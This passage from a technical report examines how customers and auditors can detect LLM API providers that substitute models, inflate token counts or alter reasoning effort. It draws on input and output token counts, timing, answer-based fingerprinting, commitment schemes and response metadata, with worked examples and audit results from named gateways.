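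Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing rejected the honest model in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The single space was enough to make it reject three of the five models. Another text test, the rank-based uniformity test, rejected the honest model in 8 of 15. Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, offers a model several tools that do the same job and compares how often it picks each one. It rejected the honest model in 1 of 15. In a separate experiment, all three tests distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, so AgentProv's lower false-alarm rate did not come from missing complete substitutions.

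If an endpoint fails a text test and its input counts are too high by a constant amount, the cause may be a system prompt added by the provider rather than a different model. The auditor can repeat the test with their own system prompt, which replaces the provider's default on some services.

It is less clear how often hidden prompts explain failures on commercial endpoints. Wang and colleagues applied Gao's test to nine OpenRouter endpoints. It rejected all five that had a surplus of input tokens, but also three of the four that didn't. Even if the surplus had no effect on the result, there would be a 44% chance that the one endpoint that passed was one without a surplus. Three of the five surpluses were also only about one token, which is weak evidence of a hidden prompt.

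### Matching counts and matching models

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether counts could show that two models belong to the same family. (This is not the Chen who timed models on NVIDIA chips.) The study used 24 pairs of endpoints. Half were from the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma 4, and half were from different families. Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints in each pair, including English, Chinese, computer code, emoji and web addresses, and repeated this three times. The score for each repeat is the share of texts with the most common count difference:

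score = texts with the most common difference / texts with counts from both endpoints

In the invented table, Endpoint A would score 1 against the expected counts because all four differences are 25. Endpoint B would score 0.25 because no two of its four differences are the same.

Chen used 12 pairs to develop the test. Over the three repeats, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 1 for same-family pairs and from 0.27 to 0.53 for different-family pairs. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before scoring the other 12 pairs, the holdout set.

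Only six of the holdout pairs produced enough data in all three repeats. Rate limits blocked many requests, Google's Gemini models often returned no token count, and one pair was unavailable under the account's data policy. The test identified two of the four same-family pairs and rejected both different-family pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, at 15% to 85% for sensitivity and 34% to 100% for specificity.

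The two same-family pairs it missed were Qwen 3.8 Flash with Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. In the development set, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro without release dates in their names had scored 0.79. Another development pair, two sizes of Qwen3, scored from 0.67 to 1 across repeats. A tokenizer always gives the same count for the same text, so something else must have changed between repeats. OpenRouter may have sent the requests to hosts with different templates.

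A shared tokenizer does not show that two models are the same. Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B, for example, scored 1 in every repeat. If a provider replaced the larger model with the smaller one, the counts would still differ from the expected ones by at most a constant.

Models in the same family can have different tokenizers, because developers sometimes change them between releases. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 also uses it. The same prompt contains roughly 30% more tokens on Fable 5.2 than on Claude models released before Opus 4.7. A reseller that served one of those older models as Fable 5.2 would therefore report about 23% too few tokens, unless it adjusted the count to match.

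Two copies of the same weights need the same tokenizer, because the model was trained on that tokenizer's tokens. Their reported counts can still differ if the hosts use different templates or counting methods. An unexpected count is therefore a reason to investigate, and the pattern across many texts is more informative than the size of any one difference.

### Counts in the Forty Questions audit

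Parikh's audit is the best available check of how token counts relate to substitution on live services. It identifies models by their one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell". One model may output "petrichor" where most output "lavender", and it tends to repeat that answer. The method compares an endpoint's answers with those of 94 known models and picks the most likely match. In tests on known models, it identified the right one 92.5% of the time from 40 answers.

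Parikh then audited 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models, choosing the host for each request so that OpenRouter could not send it elsewhere. The answers matched the claimed model at 92 endpoints. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

For 95 of the endpoints, at least one other provider sold the same model, so Parikh could also compare input counts. Nineteen endpoints charged for more tokens than was usual among their peers. These included all four whose answers did not match, so a surplus raises the odds of a mismatch, but the answers from the other 15 did match. Three of those 15 were Llama 3.3 70B endpoints with 25 extra tokens, again about the length of Meta's date lines.

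Four days later, Parikh sent three new messages to the four mismatched endpoints and some of their peers:

| Claimed model | Closest match in the audit | Surplus on a one-line question | Surplus with Parikh's system prompt | Surplus on a longer message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | +19 | +1 | +19 |
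| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | +79 | +79 | +79 |

The surplus input tokens at the Kimi K2.5 endpoint almost disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt, probably because it replaced the provider's default. The answers still looked like Kimi K2's, so the default prompt had not caused the resemblance. This endpoint answered without reasoning first, while its peers reasoned on every request. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the peers, three gave usable answers, and those also looked like Kimi K2's. The provider was probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, although Parikh could not exclude Kimi K2 itself.

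The Mistral endpoint was Mistral's own API. Its answers most resembled those of a newer Mistral release in two of three runs, but the API reports identical input-token counts for both releases, so the counts could not show which one was running.

Whether the DeepSeek endpoint served a different model is also unresolved. Its counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed prefix, and two other providers with the same 79-token surplus gave answers that matched DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the suspect endpoint's reasoning was much longer than the others', and its reasoning about its instructions included whether it could call itself Gemma.

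### The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint

The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint's answers were very different from Maverick's, even though its token counts look the least suspicious of the four in the table. Its surplus is small and almost constant, as a slightly different template would produce. Of the 94 models, Gemma 4 31B best explained the endpoint's answers, while Maverick ranked 91st. Gemma 4 also ranked first in both follow-up runs.

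Parikh next asked the endpoint for the date, for any instructions it had received, and for its name and maker. The same messages went to two other Maverick providers and to providers of Gemma 4 31B. The input counts were:

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Instructions received | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

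The input-token counts exceeded Maverick's by 5 on the first message and 3 on each of the others, so a fixed prefix cannot explain the difference. The counts matched Gemma's exactly on all three messages. The text had already pointed to Gemma, and the counts confirmed it. Three short messages would be weak evidence if an auditor had instead searched dozens of tokenizers for a match.

Two of the endpoint's three answers about its name also identified it as Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. Answers from the other Maverick providers' models always named Llama and Meta. Such answers are unreliable evidence of a model's identity, but the two naming Gemma agreed with both the one-word answers and the token counts. Parikh concluded that the provider was serving Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

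Parikh reported this to the provider and to OpenRouter on October 14, 2026. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20, the endpoint was no longer listed.

Customers could have reached this endpoint without choosing it. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without specifying a host, and four came back with the suspect endpoint's token counts. The 95% interval for the share of requests routed there is wide, from 12% to 74%. Customers who didn't specify a host would have had the model substituted on only some of their requests, even if the endpoint substituted every time.

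### Checking every request

The input count is well suited to detecting partial substitution, because a customer who knows the expected count can check each request separately. If the host is honest and the template is fixed, the difference between the reported and expected counts is the same for every request. A single request with a different gap is therefore strong evidence of substitution.

Suppose the substitute uses a different tokenizer, and 90% of substituted requests have an input-token count that the claimed model would not produce. By the earlier formula for a single telltale response, the customer needs about 256 requests for a 90% chance of detecting substitution at a rate of 1%, and about 2,560 at 0.1%. The average-latency test needed 86,000 requests at 1% when the substitute was one standard deviation faster. The customer can also use the counts to identify which requests the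 substitute answered, which is seldom possible with latency.

Xi simulated such a switch by sending prompts first to GLM-5.3 and then to GPT-4o mini, as if both were one endpoint. The input-token count matched the expected GLM count on all five prompts before the switch. Afterward, the difference ranged from −7 to 23 tokens.

Ordinary traffic suits this check because it contains long and varied prompts, but the customer has to control for routing. A gateway that spreads requests over several honest hosts may produce different offsets, so the customer should fix the host or keep a separate record for each one. Counts from a single endpoint can also vary. For one prompt, the reported count for Ox Alpha was 105 tokens on one occasion and 20 on another, while the count for GLM-5.3 was always 30. Xi could not tell whether a template, caching or the accounting was responsible, and left that prompt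 out of the comparison. A customer who sees an odd count should repeat the prompt before accusing a provider.

### Substitutions that leave the count unchanged

Input-token counts can't reveal a substitution when the substitute has the same tokenizer and template as the claimed model, as smaller or older models from the same family often do. Anthropic states that a prompt has the same count on Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and on the three corresponding Mythos models. A reseller could therefore serve Fable 5 to customers paying for Fable 5.2 without changing any input count.

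Quantization doesn't change the input-token count either, because it leaves the tokenizer alone. Text tests can sometimes detect quantization. Wang and colleagues compared quantized copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the originals. Gao's test and the rank-based test flagged both 4-bit copies as different, while AgentProv flagged only the Llama one. None of the three tests flagged either 8-bit copy. Turning off reasoning is also hard to detect from the input count and mainly affects the output tokens.

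Input counts may have missed a substitution at one gateway that Lin and colleagues audited. Their classifier attributed only 47% of the gateway's answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98% on the official API. Yet the gateway reported 139,085 input tokens over the whole test, just 60 more than the official API. It may have served another OpenAI model with the same tokenizer, or calculated the count itself for the requested model. The classifier may also have been wrong. Comparing counts message by message would be a stricter test, because differences can cancel out in the totals that Lin and colleagues published.

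A dishonest provider can also falsify the count by running the claimed model's tokenizer on the prompt, which takes very little computing power, and reporting the result. Xi simulated this by sending requests to Kimi K2 and replacing its input counts with GLM-5.3's. The counts then matched perfectly, and the remaining clue was that the model called itself Kimi. Providers can suppress that clue too. Users made about 300 attempts to get Ox Alpha to reveal its identity, and none produced a credible answer.

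## What output tokens and charges reveal

The charge for a request depends on three token counts and their prices:

charge = uncached input × input price + cached input × cached-input price + output × output price

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million uncached input tokens, $1 per million cached ones and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 uncached input tokens, 8,000 cached ones and 1,500 output tokens should cost 2.0 + 0.8 + 7.5 = 10.3 cents. The output is 13% of the tokens but 73% of the charge.

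A correct bill can differ from this sum. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges half as much for batch jobs and twice as much for fast mode. It also adds 10% for processing in a chosen region, charges more for long prompts and for writing text to the cache, and has separate fees for tools such as web search. A customer who leaves out these adjustments will mistake correct bills for wrong ones.

### Three ways a bill can be wrong

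A provider can multiply correct counts incorrectly, report false counts, or report correct counts for the wrong model. Only the last of these is substitution. These invented figures show what each would do to the request above, with the input counts unchanged:

| Case | Model that ran | Output tokens generated | Output tokens reported | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bill | GPT-6 Astra | 1,500 | 1,500 | 10.3 cents |
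| Wrong arithmetic | GPT-6 Astra | 1,500 | 1,500 | 14.0 cents |
| Wrong count | GPT-6 Astra | 1,500 | 3,000 | 17.8 cents |
| Wrong model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,500 | 1,500 | 10.3 cents |

The customer can catch arithmetic errors by recomputing the bill, and Lin and colleagues found billing gaps at some gateways. Recomputing doesn't catch a wrong token count, because 17.8 cents is the right price for the reported 3,000 output tokens. Substituting another model produces the same bill as serving the advertised one, even though the same token counts on GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's prices.

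*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls false token counts "quantity inflation" and substituting a cheaper model "quality downgrade". It points out that a provider could profit from both at once. A customer who proves that a count is false has therefore found overcharging, but still doesn't know which model ran.

### Recounting the visible answer

A customer can run the claimed model's tokenizer on the answer and compare the result with the reported token count. OpenAI publishes a program, tiktoken, for this. As with input tokens, a difference that varies across many answers could mean that the provider's model uses a tokenizer other than the claimed model's.

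Small differences between the output tokens recorded and the length of the visible reply can have ordinary causes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user asked o4-mini to say hello world. The usage record listed 214 output tokens, of which 192 were reasoning tokens. That leaves 22 for "Hello, world!", which is four tokens long. The other 18 might be the "non-visible formatting tokens" that OpenAI mentions in its guide to reasoning models.

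The same text can also have more than one correct token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of "Morocco", which a model could write as one token or as three. The customer sees the same word either way, so a provider could report three tokens when the model generated one.

Their audit compares each reported count with the average number of tokens the model would use to write that text. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

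new score = old score × (1 + λE)

E is the reported count minus the expected one, and λ sets how strongly the auditor reacts to it. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score doesn't tend to grow, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit detected false counts within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which are available for open models but usually not for closed ones.

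### Why nobody outside can recount hidden reasoning

Customers cannot recount tokens when the provider hides the text, as OpenAI does with reasoning tokens. A response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers pay for all of Claude's reasoning, even if they receive only a summary or nothing. A different model writes the summary, so counting the summary's tokens would not help. Some models do return their reasoning, and OpenRouter passes it on by default.

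Hidden reasoning tokens often make up most of the output. Sun and colleagues measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token on four OpenAI models available in 2025. At 25 to 1, a customer who counts the tokens in the answer has checked only about 4% of the output tokens.

Hidden tokens can also make a correct bill look fraudulent. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported paying about 50 times the expected price. One response listed 1,107 input tokens, 1,193 answer tokens and a total of 4,598, which left 2,298 unexplained. The user suspected that an outdated client library was not displaying the reasoning count.

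### Estimating how long the reasoning should be

An auditor can check hidden reasoning by predicting its length from the question and the answer. A long proof, for example, probably took more reasoning than a one-line definition. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALACE, a system that makes this prediction.

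PALACE uses a small language model trained on questions, answers and known reasoning lengths, most of them from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is public. The training reward falls in proportion to the relative error, reaching zero when the prediction is wrong by 100% or more. A second, lighter program identifies the subject of each question and selects a version of the predictor adapted to that subject.

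A 1.5-billion-parameter predictor estimated the true length to within 33% for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of programming tasks. A simpler network that used only the lengths of the question and answer came that close on 27% of mathematics problems.

These estimates are too imprecise to judge a single response. An auditor who flagged every count more than 33% from the estimate would accuse an honest provider on about 36% of mathematics problems. Errors partly cancel over many responses, but the predicted totals were still off by 5% to 17%, depending on the subject, so a provider that overstated every count by 5% could easily go unnoticed.

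PALACE also requires the provider to release genuine examples of its model's reasoning for training. Even with good examples, an unusually low token count could come from a substitute that reasons less or from the claimed model running at a lower effort setting.

### Committing to the hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to the hidden reasoning in a form that a third party can check without reading all of it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model.

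The provider then computes a hash, a short code that changes if its input changes, for each token's embeddings. It builds a tree by hashing these codes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one code remains. The provider sends the auditor this final code, which fixes the contents of the whole tree. To check a token, the auditor asks for its embeddings and the neighboring codes, recomputes the final code and compares it with the one the provider sent. A provider that billed for tokens it had left out of the tree would fail this check.

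The provider could still pad the tree with meaningless tokens, so CoIn also tests whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The better of two versions detected the padding 94.7% of the time on average when fabricated tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one. Detection fell to 40.1% when providers forged 10% of the tokens.

Genuine reasoning can look irrelevant too, because it can include ideas that the model later drops. The answer-relevance test accepted about 88% of genuine blocks. CoIn checks more blocks before it flags a provider, which reduces false alarms but exposes more of the reasoning. In one set of tests, it checked 38% to 49% of the blocks in an honest response, depending on block size.

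CoIn needs the provider's cooperation. It commits the provider to a particular text but doesn't identify the model that wrote it. If a cheaper model produced relevant reasoning and the provider counted the tokens correctly, the bill should still pass CoIn's audit. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits of hidden token counts can miss large overstatements.

### When the answer itself is longer

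A provider paid by the token could also make the right model write longer answers and still count every token correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a test for this. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request for a longer answer. The added request normally makes the answer much longer, but it should have less effect if the provider has already lengthened the answers.

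Each question scores one point if the answer grows by no more than 60%, and another if it doesn't grow at all. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. In trials on four open models, the average false-alarm rate was below 2%. The highest rate for any model was 7.3%, with the harmless system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

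Chen and colleagues then tested 15 services that sold access to OpenAI models, and flagged seven. Six of the seven scored 3 out of 6, the lowest score that triggers a flag, and the other scored 4.

Flagging was closely correlated with the advertised model. None of the four services selling GPT-4o mini scored any points, while seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.6 Luna were flagged. The newer models may respond less to a request for length, even without interference. They can also reason before answering, and if the token counts included reasoning tokens, random variation in those tokens could hide the effect of the added request. Chen and colleagues set their threshold on Llama, Ministral and Qwen models, and they don't report running the same 40 requests on OpenAI's own API, which would show whether the threshold suits OpenAI's models.

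They describe the seven results as "consistent with" provider-induced lengthening and warn that an alert does not prove intent, misconduct or a particular mechanism. A hidden instruction to write at length could explain the results, as could an ordinary system prompt that asks for thorough answers, a different, naturally wordy model, or a false alarm. The results justify a closer look at the seven services but do not show that any of them substituted a model.

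### Did the customer get the reasoning they paid for?

Many APIs let the customer choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as low, high and max. A gateway can change this setting before it forwards the request. Lowering it saves money for a gateway that sells monthly subscriptions, and raising it earns more for one that adds a markup to each token.

The number of reasoning tokens doesn't reliably show whether the gateway applied the requested effort setting. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any effort level, and Anthropic describes effort as "soft guidance". The gateway can also change the reported count. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Liu therefore built a test that measures only whether the answers are correct (*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*).

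The SWAP method sends the same puzzle to a gateway twice, in random order. One request uses the reasoning effort the customer pays for, and the other, the control, uses a lower effort or no reasoning. A program scores both answers. If the gateway secretly treats the requests alike, the answers are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the better one. If the gateway applies the paid setting, the answer from that request should win more often.

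SWAP measures the evidence with a bet, much like the audit of visible tokens. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction f of it on the paid answer in each pair. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Since the best stake is unknown in advance, SWAP averages the result over all values of f from 0 to 1. After s wins in d pairs without ties, the evidence is:

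E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d − s) df

SWAP certifies the service when E reaches 20. Six straight wins bring E to 18.1 and seven bring it to 31.9, so seven pairs of requests, or 14 in total, can be enough. A gateway that treats both requests in each pair alike has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the auditor continues.

The number of pairs needed for an honest service is roughly:

pairs ≈ ln(20) / (ρ × [θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ))])

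Here ρ is the share of pairs without a tie, and θ is the paid answer's chance of winning such a pair. With ρ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, the auditor needs about 31 pairs. If the difference between effort levels is smaller and θ is only 0.65, the auditor needs about 131.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu could use SWAP to audit 20 of the 27 models they tried, which ruled out some of the strongest. GPT-6 Astra at low effort solved even their hardest puzzles, and an audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10. They tested SWAP on the 20 models through a gateway they built and controlled. It certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the services that lowered the effort.

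### Results from seven gateways

Zhang, Zhang and Liu ran 89 audits, each testing one model at one of seven commercial gateways. SWAP certified 69. Of the 20 failures, it classed nine as downgrades, because the answers at both settings scored closer to what low effort normally achieves, and 11 as upgrades, because they scored closer to the paid level. Six of the seven gateways failed at least one audit.

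Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced all three results:

| Gateway | Score, paid / control | Response time, paid / control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 / 0.06 | 9.2 / 1.3 seconds | Certified |
| B | 1.00 / 0.11 | 14.3 / 1.7 seconds | Certified |
| C | 0.07 / 0.05 | 1.7 / 1.8 seconds | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 / 0.93 | 9.6 / 7.8 seconds | Upgrade |

The response times are consistent with the scores. The paid request took seven to eight times as long as the control at A and B, while both requests were fast at C and slow at G. Comparing two requests to the same gateway removes much of the uncertainty about hardware, because both normally run on similar equipment.

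The comparison works only if the two settings normally take different amounts of time. When Zhang, Zhang and Liu sent requests through a channel that didn't change the setting, GPT-6.1 Sol took 28.5 seconds at the paid effort and 25.8 seconds at low effort. Because this difference is so small, nearly equal times at a gateway would reveal little.

Absolute times can also mislead. GPT-6.1 Terra normally took 14.4 seconds and scored 0.89 at the effort level paid for, but at gateway E it took 22.7 seconds and scored 0.53. A customer who judged by time might have concluded that this gateway was providing extra reasoning. In the controlled trial, lowering Gemini 3 Flash's effort cut its time from 34.1 to 7.6 seconds, and an added delay raised it back to 31.6 seconds. SWAP still did not certify the delayed service.

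Some of the 20 failures are more convincing than others. Claude Sonnet 5 normally solves 76% of its puzzles at low effort, but at gateway G it solved 2% at the paid effort and 1% at low effort. Either the gateway turned reasoning off or it used a weaker model, and both count as substitution. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 and 0.70 at gateway F, and 0.90 and 0.72 at gateway B. The gateway F result was classed as a downgrade and the gateway B result as an upgrade, although they are almost identical.

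SWAP's 5% guarantee limits how often it certifies a dishonest gateway, but not how often an honest one fails, although none failed in the controlled trial. A certificate also doesn't identify the model. SWAP compares the gateway only with itself, so a substitute model could pass if it reasons more when asked to.

Upgrades can raise the customer's bill. One gateway ran low-effort requests at a higher effort and charged for the extra reasoning, so a single request cost about five times as much as at another gateway that used the requested setting.

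### Changes in the official services

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also audited three models on four dates between October 24 and November 26, through the channel that did not change the effort setting. SWAP certified the service all 12 times, but the advantage of higher effort varied. For Gemini 3 Flash it ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points, mostly because the low-effort score moved between 71% and 87%. The audit of Claude Sonnet 5 needed 26 pairs on one date and 104 on another. Zhang, Zhang and Liu interpret these variations as drift in the official services.

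Chance could explain much of the variation in Gemini's scores between dates. The lowest score came from 38 puzzles and the highest from 36, and they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, even though they are the most extreme scores from four dates. Whether the variation is due to chance or a real change, comparing against a reference score from October could make an honest gateway appear to have substituted the model in November, whereas SWAP doesn't need a reference score.

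### Checking the count against the clock

Response times offer a rough check on hidden token counts, because a model needs time to generate each token:

implied speed = reported output tokens / generation time

In an invented example, an endpoint that usually generates 100 tokens per second reports 6,000 output tokens for a response that took 20 seconds, which implies 300 tokens per second. The 20 seconds run from sending the request to receiving the last piece, because the hidden reasoning comes before any visible text. They include queueing and prefill, so the true generation speed would have to be slightly above 300.

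Three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Tokens generated | Actual speed | Tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tripled the count | 2,000 | 100 per second | 6,000 |
| A smaller model ran | 6,000 | 300 per second | 6,000 |
| The claimed model ran on faster hardware | 6,000 | 300 per second | 6,000 |

If a provider overstates the output token count, the speed implied by that count is too high by the same factor. From one request, a customer cannot tell whether the model generated 100 tokens per second and the provider tripled the count, or the model generated 300 tokens per second and the provider counted correctly. Even if the count is correct, the customer cannot tell from speed alone whether the provider used a smaller model or faster hardware.

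Load adds further uncertainty, since a busy period can double an unchanged model's time per token, as it did in *Late but Valuable*. If a provider reported twice the true number of output tokens during such a period, the speed calculated from its reports would match that of an honest provider at a quiet time.

The customer can count and time the visible part of the answer, which can help in checking the billed total. Suppose 500 of the 6,000 billed tokens are visible and arrive during the last five seconds, at 100 per second. If the bill is correct, the provider generated the other 5,500 in the preceding 15 seconds, at 367 per second. The same model normally writes both parts, so this difference in speed makes a false count more likely. The count may still be accurate if speculative decoding works better on the reasoning than on the answer, or if the provider runs several lines of reasoning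 in parallel and bills for all of them.

If the visible text also arrives at about 300 tokens per second, the reported count is plausible, and a smaller model or faster hardware is the more likely explanation. The speed of the provider's other models can again help distinguish the two, and worse answers would point to a smaller model.

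## What request logs and response metadata can show

The provider's records could explain an odd speed or token count, but the customer usually sees only the fields returned with each response.

### Three logs of the same request

When a customer buys through a gateway, the customer, the gateway and the host can each log the request. The customer's log can hold the exact request, the response and the time each piece arrived. The gateway's log can add the host it chose, the model name it sent there and the identifier that came back. The host's log can record which server handled the request, which weights that server had loaded and which settings it applied.

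Only the host's log can show which weights ran, and a dishonest host can falsify it. If a gateway requested the right model and the host ran a cheaper one, the gateway's log would look normal. If the gateway itself requested the cheaper model, its log would show the substitution, but the gateway has no reason to share that entry.

Customers can see parts of the other two logs. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* points to an activity page and an API where customers can look up each answer's record. OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier of up to 512 characters to a request. It logs the identifier, and its support staff can use it to check whether and when the request arrived.

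Such an identifier could expose a gateway that claims to use OpenAI but sends requests elsewhere. However, the gateway might remove the identifier. Even if it didn't, the request would belong to the gateway's account, and OpenAI might refuse to discuss it with anyone else.

### What each field can tell the customer

Most metadata fields can change for ordinary reasons:

| Field | Honest update | Load balancer | Gateway |
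|---|---|---|---|
| Returned model name | May change if the customer requested a general name | No effect | Can rename the model |
| System fingerprint | Usually changes | Can alternate between machines with different configurations | Can remove it, or change it by switching hosts |
| Request identifier | May change in format | No effect, since every request has a new one | Can substitute its own |
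| Cached-token count | May fall to zero | Falls if the request reaches a machine without the stored text | Falls if the gateway switches hosts or edits the start of the prompt |
| Headers | New ones may appear | Processing time varies | Can drop or rewrite them |
| Error format | May change as the API gains features | Varies if machines run different versions | Can translate errors into its own format |

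OpenAI describes the model name in a response only as the model used for the answer. OpenAI meant customers to use the system fingerprint with the "seed" setting, which makes repeated requests more likely to return the same answer. If the answers still changed, a new fingerprint would point to a change in OpenAI's systems but would not identify the change. OpenAI also does not promise that an unchanged fingerprint means unchanged weights. The seed setting is now deprecated, and OpenAI's sample responses omit the fingerprint.

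Some fields are easy to misread. The openai-version header gives the API version, currently 2020-10-01, and does not identify the model. OpenAI reserves the right to change the length and format of its identifiers, so an unfamiliar format is not a sign of substitution. The service tier in a response is the one OpenAI used, which can differ from the one the customer requested. Responses to fast mode requests are labeled "priority", and this does not indicate an error.

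A usage record can also be missing for innocent reasons. When OpenAI streams an answer, it sends the usage record in an extra piece at the end, so an interrupted stream may not include one. Gateways can cause such interruptions. Anthropic warns that during a long pause for reasoning, a stream may carry only "ping" messages. If a gateway removes or delays them, the customer's program may time out.

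Anthropic's gateway documentation lists request headers that gateways should forward unchanged, including the API version header. Gateways may use or ignore anything not on that list. A customer who compares a gateway's headers with those of the official API will therefore find many differences unrelated to the model.

### Rules that differ between models

Metadata is more informative when two models follow different documented rules. OpenAI rounds the cached-token count down to a multiple of 128 for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, but reports the exact count for GPT-5.6 and later. Suppose a gateway sells GPT-5.6 and reports three different cached counts, all multiples of 128. If the counts were exact, this would happen by chance about once in two million. More likely, the gateway is serving an older model, or some software along the way is rounding the counts.

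The minimum prompt length for caching can also differ between models. OpenRouter lists a minimum of 1,024 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4,096 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A customer who pays for Sonnet 4.6 could turn on caching and send a 2,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token prompt several times each. If only the longer prompt ever produces cached tokens, the provider may be serving Haiku 4.5 instead. The customer should first run the same test on the official API, because a host can change its minimum.

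Errors can also distinguish models. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that on Amazon's Bedrock service, Claude models older than Opus 4.8 reject a request that contains a system message in the middle of the conversation, while newer ones accept it. If an endpoint sold as Opus 4.8 rejected such a request, an older model might be running.

The gateway can hide this clue by accident. Wang and colleagues work on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. One version of it moved all system messages to the start of the request, which prevented the errors. Customers using that version would not have seen this difference between the older and newer models. A dishonest gateway operator could do the same on purpose, or rewrite the error.

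### A 25-turn conversation

Cached-token counts are relevant to substitution because a model can't use the key-value cache of a model with different weights. If a provider switches models mid-conversation, the new model has to process the whole history again.

In a hypothetical conversation of 25 turns, a new message arrives about every minute. The provider still returns a fingerprint and follows OpenAI's current caching rules. The instructions take up 6,000 tokens, and each turn adds 800. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, cached tokens cost $1 per million and cache writes cost $12.50 per million.

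| Turn | Fingerprint | Input tokens | Cached tokens | Charge for input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6,800 | 0 | 8.5 cents |
| 13 | A | 16,400 | 15,600 | 2.6 cents |
| 14 | B | 17,200 | 0 | 21.5 cents |
| 15 | B | 18,000 | 17,200 | 2.7 cents |
| 25 | B | 26,000 | 25,200 | 3.5 cents |

At turn 14 the fingerprint changes, the cached tokens drop to zero and the input costs about eight times as much as on the turn before. A substitute that took over at turn 14 would produce this pattern, but so would several other events:

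| Explanation | Why the cache is empty | Why the fingerprint changes | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy period | The request went to a machine that had not seen the conversation | That machine has another configuration | Whether fingerprint A returns later |
| Software update | The updated server started with an empty cache | The configuration is new | Whether other conversations changed at the same time |
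| New hidden instructions from the host | The start of the prompt no longer matches | The fingerprint may cover those instructions | Whether other conversations changed at the same time |
| Gateway switched hosts | The new host has no record of the conversation | The new host has its own fingerprint | The gateway's record of the request |
| Long pause | The stored results expired | An update took place during the pause | The time between turns |
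| Edit near the start of the prompt | The start no longer matches | Coincidence | The exact requests sent at turns 13 and 14 |

The first explanation is common enough that OpenAI documents it. Its caches are on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to other machines. Cached results for recent models last at least 30 minutes, so expiry is unlikely in this conversation. For many older models, they typically expire after 5 to 10 minutes without use.

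The customer's own software may also have changed the start of the prompt without anyone noticing, for example by adding a timestamp to the instructions or reordering the list of tools. Changing the reasoning effort in the main request settings can have the same effect, because it can alter hidden instructions that OpenAI places before the customer's text.

The gateway might have changed hosts. OpenRouter normally keeps a conversation with the host that has its cache, but moves it to the next-best host if the first becomes unavailable. Customers who use one of OpenRouter's automatic routers have agreed to let OpenRouter choose the model, but they can keep the same model throughout a conversation by supplying a session identifier.

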